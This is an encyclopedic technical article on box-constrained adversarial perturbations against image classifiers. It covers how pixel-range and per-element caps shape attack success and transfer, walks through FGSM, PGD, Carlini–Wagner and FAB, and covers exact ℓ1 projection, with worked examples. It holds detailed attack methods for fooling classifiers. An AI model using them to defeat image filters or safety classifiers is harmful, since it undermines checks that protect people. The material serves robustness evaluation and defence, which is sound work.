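# Box-constrained adversarial perturbations: how lower and upper bounds shape an attack's strength and transfer

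## What lower and upper bounds allow an attacker to do

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to a machine-learning model's input to cause an error. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph by amounts too small for most people to notice, and the model then labels it wrongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep neural networks, the models behind most modern image recognition, are vulnerable to such changes. A perturbation is box-constrained when each of its elements, such as the change to one pixel, has a lower and an upper bound. Most published figures for how easily an attacker can fool an image model depend on these bounds, and loosening, tightening or removing them can change the figures greatly.

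The models attacked are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes a list of numbers, computes a score for each label in a fixed set, and returns the label with the highest score. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities, three per pixel in a colour picture, usually on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). The scores also depend on a large set of internal numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that grows as the scores get further from the correct answer.

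Training relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the original input x, so the model receives x + δ. The assumptions made about the attacker are called the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides into goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can still build a perturbation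 on a different model, the surrogate, and try it on the target. If it works, the attack is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer between networks with different designs and different training data. The lower and upper bounds are part of the attacker's capabilities, meaning what the attacker may do.

Two numbers usually summarise the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal; for classifiers, these are usually only the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 630 of those, the success rate is 70% and the robust accuracy is 27%. The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which the developer generates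 perturbed inputs during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. A certificate gives stronger assurance because it is a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the model's output.

### From a cap and a pixel range to a box

A box constraint limits each element δ_i of the perturbation to its own interval, ℓ_i ≤ δ_i ≤ u_i. It is called a box because the allowed perturbations fill a rectangle when there are two elements and a rectangular block when there are three. Two common limits have this form. The first is the valid range of the input, which requires, for example, that a pixel stay between 0 and 1 after the change. The second is the same cap c on the absolute value of every element, |δ_i| ≤ c. Many papers write the cap as ε and call it an ℓ∞ bound, because the ℓ∞ norm (or max norm) of a perturbation is the largest absolute value among its elements.

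Where both limits apply, the tighter one decides on each side:

ℓ_i = max(−c, −x_i) and u_i = min(c, 1 − x_i).

When intensities run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 under a cap of c = 0.1 can fall by 0.1 but rise by only 0.05. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) writes the bounds this way. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already used the same rule in its clipping formula, for intensities from 0 to 255. At c = 1 the cap has no effect, since no pixel can move by more than 1 and stay in range. At c = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier can do better than random guessing against the best attack, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

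*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the cleanest argument for capping the change. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard differences below 1/255, and a classifier has no good reason to respond to anything smaller. Most caps used in practice are larger and rest on a looser premise, that a small change does not alter the true label. How small the change must be depends on the data. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read handwritten digits under noise of up to 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, unrecognisable.

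Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that small changes have much to do with real attackers. For example, someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter can crop the picture visibly, because viewers will tolerate it. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, but defend them as a well-defined test, arguing that a model that fails inside a small box will almost certainly also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

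A total budget B limits the perturbation as a whole, most often through the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) or the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). Changing one pixel therefore leaves less of the budget for the others, whereas a box limits each pixel separately. For example, moving every value by 0.01 gives the same ℓ1 norm as moving 1% of the values by 1, but the second perturbation has an ℓ2 norm ten times larger, and a box that caps each change at 0.01 allows only the first.

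### The best attack on a linear score

For a linear score the effect of the bounds has an exact formula. Let the score be w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight, and let the attacker want to raise it. The perturbation adds the sum of w_i δ_i. Since each δ_i has its own interval, the attacker can treat the elements one at a time, and each term is a straight line in δ_i, so its largest value lies at an end of the interval. A positive weight calls for the upper bound and a negative weight for the lower one. The greatest possible gain is

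Σ_i max(w_i ℓ_i, w_i u_i),

and the attacker reaches it with every element at one of its bounds, that is, at a corner of the box.

Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.95, 0.5, 0.02) and c = 0.1.

| Element | w_i | x_i | ℓ_i | u_i | Best change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | −0.1 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.05 |

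The total gain is 0.25. An attacker who ignored the valid range would calculate a gain of 0.35, which is c times the sum of the absolute weights. Achieving it would require setting the first value to 1.05, which is outside the range. If values can only increase, as when a malware writer can add features to a program but not remove any, every lower bound becomes 0. The second element then contributes nothing, and the gain drops to 0.15.

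These differences can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose the original score is 1.41 and the label flips at 1.6, so the attacker must raise the score by 0.19. The attack works inside the two-way box but fails inside the one-way box. Since 0.15 is the exact maximum increase in the one-way box, this failure certifies that no perturbation within it can flip the label. The two-way box also allows a larger decrease than increase, because the first value has more room below it than above, and an attacker could lower the score by 0.31.

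The best perturbation under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget differs from the best one under a cap on each element. If we ignore the valid range, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 0.1 gains the most, 0.2, by changing only the first element, which has the largest weight. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the best attack changes the elements in proportion to their weights and gains about 0.23. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives the formula for all such norms. A linear model is safer against a capped attacker when the sum of its absolute weights is small. Against an ℓ1 attacker the largest weight matters most, so *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) recommends a training penalty that evens out the weights.

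Post-hoc clipping means cutting a finished perturbation down to the bounds without optimizing it again. For a linear score in a box, this doesn't weaken the attack. In the example, the attacker who ignored the valid range chose (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and clipping turns that into (0.05, −0.1, 0.1), the best corner. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.3, however, clipping does weaken it. An attacker who considers only the budget puts all 0.3 on the first element, and clipping leaves 0.05 of it, for a gain of 0.1. An attacker who respects both the budget and the box from the start finds the same corner as before, which uses 0.25 of the budget and gains 0.25.

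Goodfellow and colleagues saw that small caps are dangerous when an input has many elements. With n elements and an average absolute weight m, a cap of ε allows a gain of εmn, which grows with n even when the cap is fixed. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, changes of 1/255 per value, each with the best sign, add up to a gain of about 5.9. If the signs are random, the expected gain is zero, and with weights of equal size the typical gain or loss is smaller than the best corner's gain by a factor of √n, here almost 390.

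### The corner rule, once and repeatedly

A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is nearly so, with the gradient in the role of w. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method of 2014. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign:

δ = ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. This is the corner rule for a box with a cap and no pixel range. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method is exact. A model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error at ε = 0.25. On a small neural network for all ten digits the same cap produced 89.4% error. For networks in general the single step is an approximation, and *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the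 loss*, a 2018 paper, proves that it falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε². Halving a small cap thus cuts the possible shortfall to about a quarter.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method repeats the gradient step. Each time, it moves every pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale, clips the result to the box, and computes a new gradient at the new point. Clipping each element is the same as projecting onto the box, which means replacing a perturbation with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. They used a rule of thumb to choose the number of steps, making it just enough to reach the edge of the box.

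*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it standard to start projected gradient descent from random points. The attacker picks a random point in the box, takes a signed step of size α, projects the result back into the box, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The attacker may then restart from another point. Each step applies the corner rule to a small box of half-width α around the current point. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) shows that the steepest direction depends on the norm, so an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack needs a different projection and a step other than the signed one.

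Such a climb may not end at the highest point, because a network's loss can have many separate peaks inside the box. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is limited to the networks they tried. Carlini and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 steps to suffice at a cap of 8/255 on standard image sets, but cite a case that needed a million. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise puts the number of iterations needed for an accurate estimate of robustness in the thousands.

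Adversarial training uses the same methods. Mądry and colleagues defined its goal as finding the weights that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Projected gradient descent approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training handles the outer minimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on their one-step attack, which reduced error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of +ε or −ε per pixel left the error at 86.2%, roughly as expected, since the effects of random signs tend to cancel out.

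### Why a larger box cannot weaken the best attack

Lowering a box's lower bounds or raising its upper bounds keeps every perturbation the attacker already had. For a fixed model, set of inputs and goal, the best attacker can therefore still beat every input it could beat before, so the best achievable success rate cannot fall. Raising c has this effect because the lower bound max(−c, −x_i) never rises and the upper bound min(c, 1 − x_i) never falls. For the same reason, a certificate that no perturbation in a box achieves the goal also holds for every box inside it.

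By this argument, a larger budget cannot lower an attack's success rate, but it may not raise it either. Carlini and colleagues therefore go a little too far in their checklist when they ask evaluators to verify that a larger budget strictly increases success. The rate stays flat once the attack succeeds on every input, or when the larger budget allows no useful new perturbations.

The argument also concerns the best perturbation, which nobody can usually compute for a neural network. A measured success rate is a lower limit on the best achievable one, and it can fall when the box grows. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ raises the loss by δ − 5δ². Under a cap of 0.1, the fast gradient sign method jumps to 0.1 and gains 0.05, the true maximum. Under a cap of 0.2, the best gain is still 0.05, but the method follows the same initial upward slope to 0.2 and gains nothing. Iterative attacks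 are less crude, but they have a fixed number of steps, often scale their step size to the box, and may settle on a different peak when the box changes. Shirian and colleagues measured such declines in 2026 and attributed them to limited computation. Evaluators can avoid recording a decline by doing extra runs under tighter caps and counting those successes under looser caps, where they remain valid.

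Kurakin and colleagues' results on 50,000 photographs show a milder form of this problem. Their basic iterative method stopped improving at a cap of about 48 on the 0–255 scale. With the same boxes, the one-step method went on to reduce accuracy almost to 0 at a cap of 128. The larger boxes therefore contained successful perturbations that the iterative method did not find.

*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes how the same kind of failure made AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers, look strong. The defence's evaluation reported that attacks stayed below 30% success at a cap of 2.0, twice the width of the valid range, and that success sometimes fell as the cap grew. A box that size contains every possible image, including correct pictures of other classes, so the low success rate could only have been due to weak attacks. A better attack reached 92% targeted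 success at a cap of 0.25 and brought the model's accuracy to 0%.

Even with unlimited computation, a larger box can weaken transfer, because the attacker maximises the surrogate's score rather than the target's. Suppose the surrogate has the weights (2, −1, 0.5) from before and the target has the weights (1, 1, 0.5). When values may only rise, the surrogate's best perturbation is (0.05, 0, 0.1), which adds 0.15 to the surrogate's score and 0.10 to the target's. When values may also fall, the best choice becomes (0.05, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the surrogate's gain to 0.25 but reduces the target's to zero. The larger box still contains the first perturbation, which is better against the target, but the attacker cannot tell this from the surrogate's score.

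### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

Papers describe attacks as uncapped, unbounded, unconstrained or unrestricted, often without saying which limit has gone.

Shirian and colleagues use "uncapped" to mean c = 1 with a total budget still in force. A single value may go from 0 to 1, but the absolute changes must sum to no more than a tight limit, such as 4 across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.

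The "unbounded" attack in Carlini and colleagues' checklist has no cap or budget and is limited only by the valid range. It should always reach 100% success, because it can replace the input with a real example of another class. A lower rate points to a fault in the attack. Since the success rate therefore gives no information about the model, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how large a change the attack needed.

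"Unrestricted" attacks replace all numerical limits on the change with human judgement. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest on these terms. Defenders submit models that answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain, and attackers may submit any image. An attack succeeds if all the human judges agree on what the picture shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. Painting a bicycle over a bird therefore fails if the model answers "bicycle", though it would count as a success for an unbounded attack. Because the definition of success is different, we cannot use the nesting argument to rank an unrestricted success rate against an unbounded one. Gilmer and colleagues go further with "unconstrained input", where the attacker may send anything, even if it is meaningless to people.

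Researchers define "unrestricted" attacks differently. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), on attacks against laser-scanner data, applies the term to realistic inputs that a generative model produces from scratch. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, exclude such inputs and require an original image for comparison. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must misclassify it, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must be within a small tolerance of the average for ordinary images. They also include attacks that numerically limit changes to a generative model's internal representation, as long as no such limit applies to the pixels. They tested six published unrestricted attacks with 346 participants, using three attacks that altered colours and three that relied on diffusion models, and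 found that none met the standard of imperceptibility.

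## The pixel range in the first attacks

The only box constraint in the first attacks on deep image classifiers was the pixel range. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation δ with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the model give an image x a chosen wrong label t, while keeping every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1. They set no separate cap on the perturbation, so its bounds at pixel i are ℓ_i = −x_i and u_i = 1 − x_i. This kind of attack gives a distance for each image, and the success rate under any ℓ2 limit is the fraction of images whose distance is within that limit.

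### A penalty in place of the label

A label jumps from one value to another as the image changes, so it has no gradient for an optimiser to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a loss that falls as the model comes to favour t:

minimise a‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), with 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel.

The positive weight a, written c in their paper, controls how strongly the optimisation penalises changes to the image. If it is too high, the optimiser barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. They ran a line search, solving the problem for one weight after another.

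Suppose a single pixel has the value 0.2, the model outputs the target label t once the pixel reaches 0.6, the loss is (1 − pixel)², and the penalty is the squared change multiplied by a weight a. The change that minimizes the sum of loss and penalty is 0.8/(1 + a). A weight of 3 gives a change of 0.2, which is too small, and a weight of 0.25 gives 0.64, which is larger than necessary. A weight of 1 gives exactly 0.4, the smallest change that produces t. The search should therefore end at the largest weight that still succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues write that they searched for the smallest weight, which would be right if the weight multiplied the loss instead.

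In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) put the weight on the loss. They started from a tiny weight, doubled it until the attack succeeded, and then repeatedly halved the interval between a weight that failed and one that worked. Each run started from the previous best perturbation. The penalty method finds the smallest possible distance when the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys. A network's loss is not convex, so the distance found may be larger.

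For each weight, Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, usually called L-BFGS-B. This optimiser estimates the objective's curvature from its last few gradients and accepts a lower and an upper bound on every variable. Methods that use curvature tend to converge in fewer steps than plain gradient descent but need a lot of computation when there are many unknowns. Tabacof and Valle point out that this attack has only as many unknowns as the image has values. A handwritten digit had 784 and the largest images they attacked had 146,523, compared with hundreds of millions of weights in the networks of the time.

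### Distances and transfer

Szegedy and colleagues report the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for a 784-pixel digit is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by 28. On AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or under 2 steps on the 0–255 scale. For handwritten digits from the MNIST set, the average was roughly 10 to 20 times as large, ranging from 0.058 to 0.14 depending on the classifier. Among three linear classifiers, those trained with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had larger average changes (0.062, 0.1 and 0.14) but also made more errors on ordinary test digits (7.4%, 9.4% and 20%).

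They then tested each classifier on the digits perturbed to fool the others. The table gives the percentage of training digits that each classifier mislabelled. The number after "Linear" is the strength of the weight decay, and "100-100" and "200-200" are networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The last classifier is a linear one on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images.

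| Perturbations made on | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | 100-100 | 200-200 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
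| 200-200 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
| Random noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Nothing (original digits) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

Some of these error rates are not evidence of transfer. The most heavily penalised linear classifier mislabelled 21.1% of the digits perturbed to fool the 100-100 network, but it already mislabelled 21.2% of the original digits. The clearest transfer came from the two linear classifiers whose perturbations were largest. Direction also mattered. Random noise with a distortion of 0.1 caused no errors on the 100-100 network, while perturbations of the same size from a linear classifier caused a 35.9% error rate.

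Because the attack set no common cap on perturbation size, the table alone can't separate the effect of size from that of the source model. Szegedy and colleagues isolated the effect of size in a further experiment. They trained three networks on two separate halves of the digits, attacked the test digits, and then enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1. For perturbations made on one network, this raised error from 26.2% to 98% on a differently shaped network trained on the same half, and from 5.9% to 43% on a network of identical design trained on the other half. Across all six pairs of source and target, error rose from 5–26% to 22–98%, while noise of the larger size left error below 3%. The smallest successful perturbation only just crosses the source model's boundary, so a target whose boundary lies slightly further out will often still answer correctly. The paper does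 not mention clipping the enlarged images back to the pixel range, so some pixels may have fallen outside it.

### Three ways to keep Adam inside the range

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, rebuilt the attack around Adam, an optimiser widely used to train networks, which has no built-in way to handle bounds. They minimised ‖δ‖² + b·f(x + δ), where f is how far the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score of t, or 0 if t already has the highest score. (A confidence parameter can set a minimum lead for t, which helps transfer.) The weight b, which they too call c, multiplies the loss this time, so they searched for the smallest value that worked.

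They tried three ways to respect the range:

- clip every pixel to [0, 1] after each step, which they call projected gradient descent;
- let δ roam freely but clip the image inside the objective, replacing f(x + δ) with f(min(max(x + δ, 0), 1));
- optimise a new variable w_i, with no bounds, and set δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1) − x_i. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel x_i + δ_i always lies between 0 and 1.

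Each can go wrong on a single pixel. In this example, a pixel starts at 0.95, and the loss pushes it up with a slope of 1 for three steps. The loss then pushes it down with the same slope because other pixels have changed. The step size is 0.1, and the example omits the distance term. The table shows the value the model receives.

| Step | Push | Clip each step, no momentum | Clip each step, momentum | Clip in objective | tanh |
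|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| 1 | up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.951 |
| 2 | up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 3 | up | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.953 |
| 4 | down | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.952 |
| 5 | down | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.951 |
| 6 | down | 0.7 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.950 |

With momentum, the optimiser moves the pixel by a running total of past pushes, here keeping 90% of the total at each step. The total grows to 2.71 during the upward steps, even though the pixel reached its limit on the first one. The next two downward pushes only use up this surplus. Adam also keeps a running average of gradients, so clipping can disturb it in the same way.

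When the objective includes the clipping, the optimiser's variable reaches 1.05 at the first step, while the model receives 1. A small change to the variable then has no effect on the model's input, so the gradient of f with respect to the variable is zero and the later downward push never reaches it. The distance term in Carlini and Wagner's formula still pulls the variable back towards the original pixel, but that pull doesn't depend on the model.

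The slope of the tanh substitution is never exactly zero inside the range. For a pixel value p, it is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 at mid-grey, 0.095 at 0.95 and 0.002 at 0.999. Plain gradient descent multiplies by this slope twice, once in the gradient for w and once when the change in w becomes a change in the pixel. A step that would move the pixel by 0.1 without the substitution moves it by 0.0009 at 0.95 and by 0.0000004 at 0.999. Adam largely removes one of the two factors by rescaling each variable's gradient by its recent size. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½. This matters for MNIST, where most pixels are completely black.

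In their comparison on 1,000 MNIST cases, all three methods succeeded every time with the loss f above. The average ℓ2 norms of the perturbations were:

| Target label | Clip each step | Clip in objective | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest for each image | 1.95 | 2.18 | 1.94 |
| Random | 3.41 | 4.11 | 3.47 |
| Hardest for each image | 5.89 | 7.50 | 6.03 |

Clipping in the objective clearly performed worst. Clipping after each step did only slightly better than the tanh substitution, but Carlini and Wagner built their ℓ2 attack on tanh. The choice of loss made a bigger difference. When they computed f from the model's output probabilities instead of its raw scores, success on random targets fell to 74% with clipping after each step, 63% with clipping in the objective and 44% with tanh. Tanh probably did worst here because the probabilities barely change near the original image, and the tanh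 slope shrinks an already tiny gradient.

The choice of loss also determined whether attacks could defeat defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on another network's output probabilities in a way that makes its answers extremely confident. Distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image. L-BFGS had failed against distilled networks because the gradient of its loss was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. It no longer failed with the new loss, so its handling of the pixel range had not caused the failure.

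Carlini and Wagner optimised over continuous values and then rounded them to the 256 levels of a stored image. If rounding made an attack fail, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time. Rounding seldom matters at a cap of 0.1, but their perturbations were often far smaller, so it could affect them. On an ImageNet network, their ℓ∞ attack could produce any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

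### An exact step inside the box

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, noted that the main fast attacks ignored the pixel range and clipped their results afterwards. They took the same linear approximation of the network and found the smallest perturbation that crosses its boundary without leaving the range. For the ℓ2 norm the solution is

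δ_i = λw_i, cut to the interval from −x_i to 1 − x_i,

where w_i is the gradient of the target label's score minus the current label's score. As λ rises from zero, every pixel moves in proportion to its weight until it reaches a bound, and the rest carry on. The only unknown is λ. Sorting the values of λ at which pixels hit their bounds locates it, in a time that grows as d log d for d pixels. If no image in the range crosses the approximate boundary, the algorithm detects that too. They give similar procedures for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

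The earlier linear example, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and pixels (0.95, 0.5, 0.02), shows the benefit of this. The score must still rise by 0.19, but there is no cap. Ignoring the pixel range, the smallest change that achieves this is about (0.072, −0.036, 0.018). Clipping reduces the first element to 0.05, so the gain drops to 0.145 and the attack fails. The exact solution is (0.05, −0.072, 0.036), which changes the other two pixels more to make up the shortfall. Under a cap alone, clipping did no harm and this adjustment was not needed. Repeating the clipped step would approach the exact solution, but each repeat closes only 24% of the remaining gap and, on a network, requires computing a new gradient.

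Hein and Andriushchenko did not test their method against clipping. The closest evidence comes from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), which introduces FAB, an iterative attack that uses the exact step. If no point in the box reaches the approximate boundary, FAB moves to the corner of the box nearest that boundary. The paper compares FAB with DeepFool, an earlier attack that also treats the network as linear at each step but clips afterwards. Over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five ℓ2 limits each, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. FAB also stays close to the original image and moves back towards it after each success, and the experiments do not isolate the effect of the exact step. On larger photographs, projected gradient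 descent did slightly better than FAB under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits.

### What attack libraries use now

These attacks are mostly no longer used to measure a model's strength, but their ways of handling the range are still in use. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors, giving each the same number of model evaluations. For ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, four of the five best attacks were forms of projected gradient descent, which clips after each step. Versions of DeepFool were among the worst, and L-BFGS appears in neither the best nor the worst group. Details of the code could matter more than the choice of method. One library's version of a leading ℓ1 attack scored 26% on their scale, while the original scored 90.9%, largely because the default number of restarts was different.

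The attack from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) is among the leading minimum-distance attacks. It takes projected steps within a norm limit, tightens the limit after a success and loosens it after a failure, and keeps the image in the pixel range. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also adopted the tanh substitution, using it for attacks under four norms in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The torchattacks library still includes Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, and *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) used both to test a detector.

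*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) still clips to the pixel range only once, after the last step, although it enforces its cap at every step. The attack can therefore compute gradients at images with pixel values outside the valid range. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) returns to the penalty form, comparing optimisers on a weighted squared ℓ2 norm inside a box of equal caps.

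RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, reports robust accuracy at a single perturbation limit. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes FAB. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for returning to measuring smallest distances, which give robust accuracy at every limit. When they moved the ℓ2 limit away from RobustBench's standard value on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

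## A total budget inside the pixel range

As the linear example showed, clipping to the pixel range does no harm under a cap but can weaken an attack with a total budget. Early ℓ1 versions of projected gradient descent projected each step onto the ℓ1 ball, the set of all perturbations within the budget, and then clipped the image to the pixel range. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) proved that this method can leave part of the budget unused, and they replaced it with an exact projection. Their attack using this projection lowered the measured robustness of several published defences.

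### The shortcut and the exact projection

To project onto the ℓ1 ball, an attack shrinks every proposed change towards zero by the same amount λ. Changes smaller than λ become zero, and λ is just large enough for the rest to fit the budget. Suppose three grey pixels have the values (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), a gradient step proposes the change (1.0, 0.6, 0), and the budget is 0.5. Then λ is 0.55 and the projection gives (0.45, 0.05, 0). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.05, 0). This uses 0.15 of the budget and leaves 0.35 unused.

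The exact projection finds the nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits. It also shrinks all changes by a common λ, but it clips them before adding them up:

δ_i = sign(v_i) · min(max(|v_i| − λ, 0), r_i).

Here v_i is the proposed change to pixel i, and r_i is how far that pixel can move in that direction before it reaches its bound. If the clipped proposal already fits the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the value at which the clipped changes add up to the budget.

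| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Projected onto the ℓ1 ball (λ = 0.55) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Then clipped (the shortcut) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Exact projection (λ = 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

For a linear score with weights (2, 1, 0.5), the shortcut's perturbation raises the score by 0.25, while the exact one raises it by 0.6, the most any allowed perturbation can. If the shortcut clips first instead, it gives (0.05, 0.45, 0). This uses the whole budget but raises the score by only 0.55, because it shrinks the first pixel's change unnecessarily.

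Croce and Hein proved that the shortcut never uses more of the budget than the exact projection. Clipping lowers the total, so the exact projection can meet the budget with a λ no larger than the shortcut's, and every pixel changes at least as much as under the shortcut. The shortcut uses strictly less if the proposal exceeds the budget, projecting it onto the ball leaves some pixel out of range, and the exact projection uses the whole budget.

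They describe part of the allowed set as hidden from attacks that use the shortcut. Every allowed perturbation is technically still reachable, because the shortcut doesn't alter a proposal that already satisfies both limits. But an attack that takes long steps on a few pixels will seldom propose an allowed perturbation near the edge of the budget. A step can even undo part of the existing perturbation. Suppose the next step from (0.1, 0.05, 0) adds 0.5 to the first pixel again. The shortcut returns (0.1, 0, 0), erasing the change to the second pixel, whereas the exact projection keeps (0.1, 0.05, 0).

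Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had avoided this case with their attack, SLIDE, which skips pixels already at the edge of the range if the step would push them further out. A pixel that is only close to the edge can still overshoot it.

Croce and Hein simulated single steps from random perturbations of random images, with a budget of 12. When a step changed fewer than about 50 values, the exact projection ended at the edge of the budget, while the shortcut ended far inside it. Because SLIDE changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, they concluded that it could not easily explore large parts of the allowed set. But their simulated steps were as long as the whole budget, about four times the step size they used when running SLIDE, so the simulation probably overstates how much of the budget SLIDE leaves unused.

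### The cost of the exact projection

Finding λ takes little computation. The total of the clipped changes is piecewise linear in λ, and it falls or stays level as λ rises. Its slope can change only where a pixel leaves its bound, at λ = |v_i| − r_i, or where a pixel's change reaches zero, at λ = |v_i|. With d pixel values there are at most 2d such points. The algorithm sorts them, checks them in order until the total drops to the budget, and solves one linear equation on the piece where that happens. In the example, the total stays at 0.6 until λ reaches 0.1, when the second pixel leaves its upper bound, and then falls to 0.5 at λ = 0.2.

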